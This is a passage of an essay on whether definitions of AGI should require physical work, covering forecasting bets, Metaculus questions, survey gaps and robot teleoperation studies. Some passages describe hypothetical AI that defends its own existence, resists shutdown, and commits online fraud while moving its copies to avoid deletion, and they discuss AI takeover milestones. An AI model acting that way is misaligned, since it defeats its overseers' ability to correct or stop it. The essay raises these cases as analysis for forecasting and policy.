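- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without gluing together existing libraries;
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

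Musk did not reply within a week, but the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others matched the stake, raising it to $500,000. In *Fortune*, Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) wrote that Wozniak's coffee test had inspired the kitchen task.

Marcus's bet did not require a system to cook. To win the money, Musk needed a system that could do three of the five tasks, and Marcus later made explicit that a single system had to do all three. One that understood films and novels and wrote faultless code would have been enough.

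On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a new bet on a longer list of tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000 that AI would be able to do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Ordinary adults can do four of them: following a film, following a novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without invented facts, and learning a new video game within minutes or hours. Writing legal briefs without made-up cases and writing the 10,000 lines of code need expert skill. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, making Nobel-level scientific discoveries, and converting the proofs.

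None of the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage is physical. A discovery in chemistry might need laboratory work, but one in theoretical physics would not, and a system needs to pass only eight of the ten. Marcus and Brundage deliberately left out physical action, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. They did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. These are practical reasons for a three-year bet, not claims about what intelligence is. Both men nevertheless agreed that eight passes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

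Marcus never required an AGI to cook, so he was consistent when he co-authored the purely cognitive *A Definition of AGI* in 2025. But his lists are weak evidence that AGI has always meant a machine that can do physical work.

### Karpathy's concession

Andrej Karpathy, who was at OpenAI in its early days, has made the most direct complaint that the meaning of AGI has changed. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that when OpenAI started, AGI meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at human performance or better. He said he had kept to that definition while other people made up new ones. He said the first thing they drop is physical work, and called this "a pretty major concession compared to the original definition".

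He also guessed that 10% to 20% of the economy is pure knowledge work that someone could do from home, though he stressed that he didn't know the numbers. Even that share would be worth a few trillion dollars in the United States alone.

Karpathy's version of the definition is stricter than the one OpenAI published. He remembers it as covering "any" economically valuable task, so a single physical job that AI can't do would be enough to disqualify a system. The 2018 charter says "most economically valuable work", which makes the answer depend on how much work is physical. Karpathy guesses that a system confined to computers would cover at most a fifth of the economy. If he is even roughly right, such a system would fail the charter's definition too, so the charter's wording includes physical work whether or not OpenAI meant it to.

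Karpathy said "We'll take it" of the concession and went on to discuss radiologists and call-centre workers without insisting on the older definition. His estimate that useful AI agents are about a decade away doesn't depend on robots either. He listed agents' weaknesses in intelligence, handling different kinds of input, using computers, and remembering what they are told, so someone could leave out physical tasks entirely and still agree with his timeline.

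In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, Daniel Miessler replied that Karpathy's definition was good for computer science but not the best one to use now. He cares most about AI replacing human knowledge workers, and has defined AGI around that since 2023. This is a sensible reason to choose a narrower definition, which does no harm if it is stated openly. It does harm when someone uses the wide meaning to explain why AGI matters and the narrow one to decide whether it has arrived. The argument from meaning is a good defence against that switch, but it cannot show that the wider definition is better, since researchers are free to redefine a technical term as long as they say so.

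### What a ten-year-old can do at home

On 4 July 2026, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objected on X to a post by Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University (LeCun, 2026). LeCun wrote that there were still no fully self-driving cars, and certainly none that could learn to drive in a few hours of practice, as any teenager can. He added that there were no domestic robots able to do "what 10-year olds can do the first time we ask them", and no robots nearly as smart as a house cat. He concluded that "The G in AGI is nonsense."

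LeCun describes two different failures. Machines can't do certain physical things at all, and they learn slowly, needing far more practice than a teenager or failing at a chore that a child manages at the first request. An evaluator can test learning speed without a robot. The video-game task in the Marcus–Brundage bet does this by requiring the system to master a new game within hours. So only part of his complaint is a reason to add physical tasks.

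LeCun doesn't draw that conclusion himself, either. He wants to abandon the term "AGI" rather than repair the test. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", which makes "general" the wrong word for an AI that matches it. If people are specialists too, a machine that proves theorems but can't tidy a bedroom has a different speciality from ours, and we can't infer anything about generality from its failure to tidy.

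Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk reject LeCun's premise and, The Decoder reports, accuse him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would solve every possible problem. Hassabis calls brains "extremely general". LeCun and his co-authors answer that even an idealised human brain could handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. Both claims can be true, because LeCun's is about all conceivable problems and Hassabis's is about the range of things people actually do.

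LeCun's housework example is a stronger argument for physical tasks if one accepts Hassabis's use of "general" to mean covering the range of human abilities. That range includes housework, nursing, plumbing, farming and looking after a toddler. A system that can do none of these lacks a large part of what people can do.

Household tasks also differ from many exam questions in that nobody has set them up in advance. Adams and colleagues point out that a coffee-making robot therefore "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". It has to combine sight, speech, planning and movement for a single purpose in a place it has never seen. Marcus told Musk in 2022 that every home is different and has its own dangers, so a general household robot would need far more intelligence than a car on roads built to a common standard. Adapting to the unfamiliar is much of what people mean by general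 intelligence. Still, a programmer repairing a large, badly documented piece of software also has to find the problems before solving them, so a test can require this ability without including physical tasks.

A single physical task can also prove less than it seems to. Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, but computers later beat the best players without becoming intelligent in any other way. MIRI's *What is AGI?* says that in the 1960s its author might have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, but Google built its car with what the piece calls "cheats", such as highly precise maps of the roads. A company could likewise build an excellent coffee robot that was useless at everything else. Testing in unfamiliar homes makes it harder for such a narrow robot to pass, and LeCun's condition that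 the robot succeed at the first request makes it harder still. A serious requirement would need many household tasks, chosen after the engineers had finished their work.

A test that requires physical tasks would also need a clear standard of comparison. No single person can do every physical job, and some people, like Hawking, can do hardly any. MIRI's author saw the same problem in Nilsson's test, doubting that any one human could pass the vocational exams for many different jobs. People who require physical tasks therefore have to compare AI with what humans can do as a group, or with what a typical person could learn. Either standard is defensible, but both are more demanding than asking whether a system is as intelligent as some particular person.

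The generality argument is a good reason to count physical ability and to report its absence prominently. Morris and colleagues would accept that physical ability should count. But the argument supports requiring it only if "general" means nearly everything people do, and LeCun's examples alone can't establish that.

### Whether thinking needs a body

The argument from grounding is that a machine might use words correctly without the words meaning anything to it. Cohen (2005) writes in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* that a standard criticism of Turing's test is that it is too focused on language and "not grounded in the physical world".

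The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this worry its best-known form in 1990, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find only more characters they didn't understand in every definition, and would never learn what any of them meant. Harnad's solution is to connect some symbols directly to things in the world, through the ability to identify those things by sense and act on them. Other symbols can then take their meaning from these. He therefore proposed a "total Turing test", in which a robot has to be indistinguishable from a person in what it does with objects as well as in what it says.

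Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar view by building machines. In his 1990 essay *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he argued that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world, and that a robot should keep sensing its surroundings instead of relying on a detailed internal model of them. He also noted that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move and perceive than to get from there to language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning is fairly simple once the ability to act in the world exists. This idea is closely related to Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy.

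These arguments can mean that having a body *causes* a mind to develop. Child development gives this some support. In Jean Piaget's theory, which Adams and colleagues used to lay out their road map, infants spend their first two years learning to reach, grasp, crawl and search for hidden objects, and learn logic much later. But this describes how humans learn, and a machine might develop the same abilities in another way.

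Language models are strong evidence that another route exists. They learned mostly from text, yet *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 nine of the ten points for general knowledge, a domain that includes knowing what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete. Karpathy calls such models "ghosts" rather than animals because they are trained to imitate documents that people put on the internet. He thinks this training does roughly what evolution did for animals, though more crudely, by supplying knowledge and ability at the start. A newborn zebra, for example, runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned by practising.

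Defenders of grounding can reply that people with bodies wrote the documents models are trained on, and that the zebra inherited its instincts from ancestors with bodies. Models therefore depend on human experience of the world. That reply is true, but it gives up the claim that each system needs its own body. A model that correctly predicts that a dropped bottle will break has that knowledge, even if the knowledge came from people who had dropped bottles.

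What a model learns secondhand about the physical world may still have gaps. GPT-5 scored zero on visual reasoning tasks about zipping a suitcase and turning patterned blocks, perhaps because it lacked experience handling objects. But it may also have needed more or better training images, and one model's score from 2025 isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

LeCun's position is a moderate version of the causal claim. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he said that systems able to manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He wants systems that build models of the world from sensory input and use them to plan, and he has suggested that they could learn intuitive physics from video, which doesn't require handling objects. If he is right, the natural test is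 whether a system can predict what will happen in a scene and plan accordingly, and this could be tested on a screen.

The more radical claim is that bodily action is part of thinking, not only a way of learning to think. Murray Shanahan comes closest to this claim in his 2010 book *Embodiment and the Inner Life*. He treats thought as an addition to the loop in which an animal perceives, acts and perceives the result. A thinking animal can rehearse an action in its mind before performing it. On this account, reasoning grows out of the control of movement. In a 2022 paper, he added that a language model on its own predicts which words are likely to follow others and cannot check them against the world. He therefore thought it misleading to say that such a model "believes" things in the full human sense, though the description becomes more reasonable as a system gains ways to observe the world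 and act in it.

If the radical claim is true, physical skill belongs in a test of intelligence for the same reason that memory does. But good performance by a system without a body can never count against the claim, because its defenders can always say that the system isn't really thinking. Test builders need something they can observe, and Shanahan's idea of inner rehearsal provides it, because an evaluator can ask a system to work out the consequences of an action before anyone takes it. The idea also fits people who become paralysed, who can still imagine movements they can no longer make. But a test of imagined action could run in a realistic simulator, so even this form of the argument doesn't require a robot.

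### Two forecasts, with and without a robot

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has two questions that show how a physical requirement works in practice. They ask when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" one. In both, a single unified system has to meet every criterion and be integrated enough to explain, for instance, how it solved a problem.

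| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in typed conversation | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which ask what an ambiguous word refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on the MMLU question set |
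| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark at the first attempt |
| Game | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None |
| Physical task | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions |
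| Median forecast, 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

The two questions differ in almost every row, so the gap of about four years can't be read simply as the time forecasters expect robots to need to catch up. The stronger question requires a long conversation with hostile judges, which is much harder than the conversation in the weaker one and may account for some of the delay. The groups of forecasters also differ, with about 1,800 people on one question and 1,900 on the other.

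Other differences work in the opposite direction. The question about weakly general AI limits the number of SAT exams in the training data. That limit is hard to meet for models trained on much of the internet, and a developer may see little point in building a system that meets it. If the limit pushes back the date for weakly general AI, the four-year gap understates the delay that robotics causes. The gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the actual delay. Metaculus could measure the delay better with a third question, identical to the one about general AI but without the model car.

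The car task is also a much narrower physical test than Wozniak's coffee test. The robot gets instructions and a known set of parts, can use whatever actuators suit the job, and has to succeed in only one demonstration. It doesn't have to find the kitchen in a stranger's house, as the coffee test requires.

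## The case for several thresholds instead of one

Metaculus runs two questions about general AI and leaves readers to decide which one matters to them. Some researchers would go further and stop arguing over what AGI means, because different decisions depend on different abilities. A government estimating how many people will have paid work in 2040 needs to know whether AI can do physical tasks such as cooking, but an electricity company that fears cyberattacks by AI does not.

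Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, defends this view in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 she rejected the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. She wrote that people could do useful things it couldn't, such as managing a profitable vending machine. But she didn't find the dispute very interesting, because "AGI" is so vague that she tries to avoid the term. She would rather forecasters choose a milestone that suits their purpose.

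### Seven types of AI

Hendrycks and colleagues want one precise definition of AGI, but they also define six other types of AI that matter for strategy. Some of these could arrive before or after AGI, so the list does not follow a fixed order.

| Type | What it can do | Physical work | A decision that might depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Yes, to produce them | Who may order synthetic DNA |
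| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure | No | How soon to strengthen the defences of power grids |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence | Unclear | How to make sure people can still shut systems down |
| AGI | Match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | No | Which mental abilities researchers should work on next |
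| Recursive AI | Do all AI research and development without people, producing markedly better AI | Unclear | Whether to limit automated AI research |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in virtually all cognitive domains | No | How to supervise work that people can't check |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people | Yes | How to fund pensions when few people earn wages |

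Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly include or exclude physical work only for AGI and Replacement AI. The other answers in the physical-work column are inferences from their wording, and the decisions are illustrations.

Hendrycks and his co-authors include physical tasks in Replacement AI because they define it by its effect on the economy. Replacement AI makes human labour economically obsolete, which could not happen while people still had to fix pipes and lift patients. They reject economic value as a measure of AGI because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

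An AGI needs the abilities that educated individuals commonly have. Replacement AI needs those abilities as well as physical skills and the specialist knowledge of nearly every trade. It also has to be affordable, so a robot that plumbed perfectly but cost ten times as much as a plumber would not count.

Self-Sustaining AI might be much less capable than an AGI. For example, a program might earn money through online fraud, rent servers with it and move its copies whenever somebody tried to delete them. It might keep going for years without being able to write a good essay. But it would depend on the people who run power stations and repair servers, and it is unclear from the definition whether this disqualifies it.

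Hendrycks and colleagues provide a task battery only for AGI and describe each of the other types in one sentence. Two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a given program was Self-Sustaining AI, much as people now disagree about AGI.

### Transformative and self-sufficient AI

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, without reference to a human mind. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone later divided the idea into three degrees. Narrowly transformative AI changes one area of society in a way that is practically irreversible. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural and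 industrial revolutions.

These definitions don't specify what the AI can do or whether it has a body. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models AI that automates only cognitive work. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and economic growth reaches 15% a year. In principle, then, AI could be transformative without robots. The drawback of these definitions is that nobody can test a new model for an effect on society that it hasn't had yet.

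Cotra's own proposal depends heavily on robots. Her milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to keep the power on and repair the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations. This removes the ambiguity in Self-Sustaining AI, because a program that runs on rented servers would stop running soon after the people who maintain the servers died.

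She chose this milestone because an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own hardware would also destroy itself. She thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

Cotra's milestone requires deployment, unlike AGI as Morris and colleagues define it. If AI could run a power station but people still did the job, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. She sees this requirement as an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who expects a longer delay disagrees with her about something important.

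The milestone would come too late to serve as a warning, however. Cotra herself thinks AI systems could control the world while still relying on people for physical work, and that nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she calls it "a pretty late milestone" and suggests weaker ones based on how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AIs, and whether those people need expertise or can just follow the AIs' instructions. She expects one or more of these to be more useful for policy.

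### Levels for robots

*A Survey* (Long, Zhao et al., 2025) gives robots their own scale, from IR-L0 to IR-L4, based on their autonomy, the complexity of their tasks, the environments they can handle and their understanding of social situations. A welding robot that follows a fixed program is at IR-L0, and a cleaning robot that reacts to its sensors by simple rules is at IR-L1. Under human supervision, an IR-L2 robot can fetch water or guide a visitor on request, avoiding obstacles on the way. An IR-L3 robot in elderly care would notice a change of mood in a patient's voice and face, then comfort the patient or raise an alarm. An IR-L4 robot would work in any environment without human help.

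This scale doesn't isolate physical skill. None of its four factors measures dexterity, so a very precise welding arm stays at the bottom while a clumsy robot that reads faces well could rank far above it. The top level also requires AGI methods in the robot's control software, so the scale can't measure physical ability independently of AGI. Long and colleagues also give no tests or pass marks for the levels.

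### Two survey questions, 56 years apart

Forecasts of when AI will reach these thresholds depend on the wording of the question. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks some of them when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks others about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines to "carry out the task better and more cheaply" than human workers. Both definitions include physical work, so they are closer to Replacement AI than to a cognitive AGI.

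In surveys, AI researchers predict that machines will be able to do every task (high-level machine intelligence) decades before they can do every occupation (full automation of labour). Full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, because an occupation consists of tasks. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) presents the newest survey round, conducted in December 2024. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2042 but of doing all occupations only by 2098, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

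In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found a 69-year gap between when respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task (2047) and when they expected full automation of labor (2116). A year earlier the gap had been about 105 years, with full automation expected in 2164. Both dates have moved closer, and the gap has shrunk by about a third.

Different people answered each question, so no individual had to contradict themselves, but a difference between two groups of AI researchers is unlikely to account for a gap of half a century. AI Impacts says the reason is unclear, though the definitions and the way it asks the questions may contribute. Perhaps "task" makes people think of a piece of code or an exam question, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or an electrician, whose work involves hands, unexpected problems and responsibility for mistakes. If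 so, physical work explains part of the gap, but the survey can't show how much.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that forecasts of when AI could do every task had received far more attention than those for all occupations. It combined both sets of answers from the 2023 survey into a single estimate of 2073. That estimate is reasonable if the two questions are about the same event, but the answers suggest that respondents imagined different events.

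The newest dates also warrant some caution because only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, the sample probably under-represents those at the leading AI companies, and the answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

The gap is a problem for anyone who quotes a single date for human-level AI, but also for people who want more thresholds, since two carefully worded definitions still produced inconsistent answers. Cotra proposes describing the consequences in detail. She thinks readers stop paying attention at phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all", and that people interpret them in very different ways. A question about whether AI would survive the death of every human is harder to misread.

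### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a declaration of AGI should not change anyone's plans. Their *AGI is not a milestone*, published on AI Snake Oil in May 2025, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and its use quickly changed world politics. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt and to have no such quick effect.

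To show why people wouldn't recognise it, they imagine a much better version of o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and use tools. The improved version would always find the right page, could download any code it needed, and would beat every human at chess by running a chess engine. It might satisfy some definitions of AGI, but it could not learn a new skill from experience unless engineers updated its training, and it would probably fail badly at many real tasks.

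They expect its effects to be slow because companies first have to build useful products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to adapt the law. This took decades with electricity and computing. They also distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (what people allow it to change). A very capable system might have little power if people kept it under supervision.

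They sort definitions of AGI by whether they refer to effects on the world, humanlike inner workings or behaviour in tests, and find a flaw in each kind. Nobody can measure a system's effects until years after its release. Inner workings are hard to observe, and developers can train systems to pass tests without making them useful. A laboratory test also can't show that AI outperforms a medical researcher at the whole job, because the job includes experiments on people, which society shouldn't let AI run on a large scale.

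This is a strong argument against expecting the economy to change on the day somebody announces AGI. It is less convincing about thresholds for particular dangers. A single attacker could do harm with Cyberwarfare AI as soon as they had it, even if no ordinary business had adopted it, and would willingly give it power. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay. They also accept that they could be wrong about AI that improves itself, and they want early warning systems for it. They note that definitions of AGI don't capture this kind of AI, which is a good reason to track Recursive AI separately.

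### Flattering labels and single triggers

An obvious objection to having seven thresholds is that a company would have more chances to declare success, since it could announce whichever one it had reached. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare success because some of their market value may depend on promises of AGI.

A single label doesn't prevent this either. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra described a panel where the moderator had given AGI a very demanding definition. Some panellists expected AI to do everything the best human experts can within five years, but also to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. When she asked about this tension, they retreated to saying that we more or less had AGI already, which changed the meaning of the term. Separate names would have made the change easier to notice. A company that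 committed to a threshold before testing would also find it harder to pick a flattering one afterwards.

Another objection is that a contract, a law or a forecast needs one condition that is either met or not, and a profile of results doesn't supply one. The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is an example. *Why there is no AGI*, a post on the personal blog natlikethat, reports that OpenAI's board could originally end Microsoft's rights to its technology by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. It also reports that the companies replaced that clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. They still needed a trigger, but a date was easier to agree on than a definition of AGI.

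Forecasters can also set a single clear threshold without mentioning AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take human experts at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good forecasting record) gave the same chance by 2028. A law on dangerous systems could likewise use a single tested ability as its threshold. The practical objection therefore shows that each decision needs a clear threshold, but different decisions can have different ones.

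### A report with separate results

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's cognitive profile as well as its total AGI score. A fuller report could extend this to physical skill, duration and autonomy. Here is what one page might contain for Heron, an imaginary system with invented results:

| | Test | Heron's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Unpublished tasks for ten mental faculties, each run five times | Above the human median on eight; 31st percentile for learning and 44th for metacognition | 1,000 adults with the same instructions and tools |
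| Physical | 40 household tasks in ten unfamiliar homes, with one named two-armed robot | 22% completed | 81% by people controlling the same robot remotely |
| Duration | Software tasks of increasing length, then 12 three-week projects with a supervisor answering questions | 50% time horizon of 30 hours, 80% horizon of five hours; five projects finished | All 12 finished by skilled programmers |
| Autonomy | 12 similar three-week projects with nobody available to help | One finished | Ten finished by skilled programmers |

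The page would also give the system's version, the test dates and a margin of error for each result. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task, especially one with several steps. Errors can also come from badly written tasks or tasks that don't isolate the faculty they are meant to test.

Scoring duration and autonomy separately shows that Heron finishes five long projects with a supervisor but only one without, which a single score would hide. A software company might therefore use Heron for such projects if somebody could answer its questions and check the result, though the company would still have to test Heron on its own work. The report also wouldn't show whether Heron was Replacement AI, because it contains no costs and covers only a few kinds of work.

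A care home would look mainly at the physical result. People complete 81% of the household tasks using the same robot, so the robot's arms can't be the cause of most of Heron's failures on those tasks, and buying better arms might not help much.

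## Whether robots lack a body or an ability

If a person can steer a robot through a task that its own software fails, the robot needed better control, not a better body. This teleoperation test helps check the argument that physical tasks measure a system's actuators rather than its mind. If most failures disappear once a person takes over, a battery without manipulation tasks leaves an ability untested, as well as hardware.

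### The teleoperation test on real robots

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an expert human operator with π0.5, a robot-control model from Physical Intelligence, on the same robot arm. The operator completed all three tasks on every attempt. Working alone, the model moved a marker off a plate in half of its attempts, closed a drawer in a quarter and opened a cabinet door in one out of twenty.

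Thirteen less practised people, watching through a webcam, then used the arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They succeeded in 34.5% of attempts, against 8.3% for the software. Zhou and colleagues also let them share control with the software. In the most successful version, the software drove the arm but the person overrode it while they used the joystick, and success rose to 77.4%.

These results let us roughly separate failures of control from failures of the body. Let *s* be the software's success rate and *b* the best rate anyone has achieved with the same body. Better control would have prevented failure in at least *b* − *s* of all attempts, and the body can account for failure in at most 1 − *b*.

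| Task | Software alone (*s*) | Best result with a person (*b*) | Failures due to control, at least | Failures due to the body, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a marker off a plate | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Close a drawer | 25% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Open a cabinet door | 5% | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Stack cups; take out a pen | 8.3% | 77.4% | 69.1% | 22.6% |

The first three rows come from a single expert, and the zeros mean only that nobody saw the arm fail while that expert controlled it. The last row shows how easily the test can mislead. From the thirteen people's unaided results, one would have attributed about 26 points of failure to control and 65 to the body, but the same arm could do far more under shared control.

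A person who completes a task by controlling the robot therefore shows that its body is adequate, but one who fails may have been limited by the joystick or their own skill. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) introduced an interface that let people install a light bulb and hammer a nail with a robot hand. None of the earlier interfaces in the comparison could reliably manage either task, so anyone who had run the test with those would have wrongly concluded that the hand was inadequate.

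The expert's advantage doesn't seem to come from standing in the same room and seeing things the robot's cameras missed. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated tests, the operator saw the scene only on a screen, with a poor sense of depth, and still succeeded in 98.8% of attempts at ten altered household tasks, compared with 15.0% for the software.

The study also included a man who had been quadriplegic for twenty years and steered the arm with small shoulder movements. He rated his experience of controlling robots at the top of the scale, and found steering the real arm about half as demanding as the other participants did. He can't use his own hands but can skilfully control a robot arm, so it seems that a mind can keep the skill of controlling a body without having a working one, just as Hawking kept his intelligence.

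### Where the gap is small, and where the body is at fault

Software can control a robot nearly as well as a person can on some well-practised tasks. In *Teleopit* (2026), operators steering a humanoid robot put a bottle in a box in 96 of 100 attempts. Two models were trained on recordings of those 96 successes. Working unaided, one succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts and the other in 19. With so few attempts, 18 successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, but the software clearly had most of the operators' skill at this task.

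Software can outperform a person steering a robot arm by joystick when time is short. In a simulated kitchen with a 12-second limit on each step, Zhou and colleagues' software completed 91% of the steps and the operator completed 47%. When the limit was tripled, the operator completed 87%. Joystick control is slow, so a tight time limit can make a person look less capable than they are.

Much of the disadvantage of a robot body is lost time. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) compared people using their own hands with people steering two robot arms, in 40 attempts at each task. With the best interface, which included some automatic help, the operators succeeded almost as often as people working by hand, but took longer. The interface also made a large difference. Folding a towel took 157 seconds with the best one and 234 with a virtual-reality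 controller.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) removed that effect from the comparison by timing operators and software on the same arm. Both moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and people did 396 of the roughly 990 recorded runs. The best of four publicly available models was about seven times slower per item than the operators. This figure combines slowness with failure, because an item the robot loses for good counts as 240 seconds. For example, suppose an operator takes 10 seconds per item, while a robot takes 30 seconds for each of nine items and loses the tenth. The robot's average is (9 × 30 + 240) / 10 = 51 seconds, so it scores as about five times slower, although it was only three times slower on the items it moved.

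Some failures are due to the robot's body. Physical Intelligence attempted a set of household challenges devised by the roboticist Benjie Holson, including using a key and washing a greasy pan. The company reported an average success rate of 52%, after collecting less than nine hours of data for most tasks. It also reported that two of the hardest challenges were physically impossible for its robot, though a metal tool would have made one of them possible. Better software would not have helped with those two, so a battery that included them would have measured the limits of the robot's gripper.

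### How a model turns pictures into movements

Most of the programs in these tests are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Engineers usually take a model trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of people steering robots. Each recording pairs the camera images from each moment with the command the person gave then. The model learns to produce the command a person would have given.

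In Zhou and colleagues' set-up, π0.5 receives a picture from a camera beside the robot, another from a camera on its wrist, the arm's current position and an instruction in ordinary language. It outputs a short series of commands, each consisting of seven numbers. Three set how far the gripper moves in each direction, three set its rotation, and the last opens or closes it. On the real arm, the model produced eight commands about twice a second, and the arm carried them out at 15 per second before the model received new pictures.

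Models of this family produce the commands by gradually turning random numbers into a movement. In training, engineers mix a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ε* to get *x* = τ*a* + (1 − τ)*ε*, where τ lies between 0 and 1, and train the model to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement. In use, the model starts from pure noise and moves in small steps in the direction it predicts. This helps when there are several good ways to do something, because the model can produce one of them instead of averaging them. If half the operators passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that averaged their commands would drive into it.

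In a robot trained by imitation, however, small errors grow. Each one puts the arm somewhere that few recordings cover, which makes the next command worse. Zhou and colleagues saw the software choose the wrong task or get stuck in this way. Brief human corrections returned the arm to positions from which the model could finish by itself, which suggests that the model had learned the movements but not how to recover from mistakes.

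### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers can fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but have great difficulty matching a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement but very little time to work on abstract reasoning. The older skills are complex, but they feel easy because they run without conscious effort.

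That explains our surprise better than it explains the robots' failures. Animals could find their way around long before they had hands, so if the age of a skill determined its difficulty, machines should find navigation harder than handling objects. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review by the research institute Epoch AI, found the opposite. Robots already deliver food, carry goods around warehouses and inspect underwater pipes commercially, but most handling and assembly tasks are still confined to the laboratory.

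Rivière and Denain attribute this mainly to how much error a task tolerates. A robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course without consequence, but one reaching for a glass can't. Handling objects also involves contact, which depends largely on things a camera doesn't record. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from the group Grid Robotics, lists mass, friction, stiffness and force among them. Simulators model contact less accurately than the motion of rigid objects, so a skill practised in simulation may fail on a real table.

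Scarce data is another cause. People have published enormous amounts of text and code, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard their fingers press on a jar lid. OpenAI trained its early programming model Codex on code from 54 million public repositories. DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, took 50 people on three continents a year to make and contains about 350 hours of activity. Videos of people doing chores are far more plentiful, but they don't record force, and most don't record exact hand positions.

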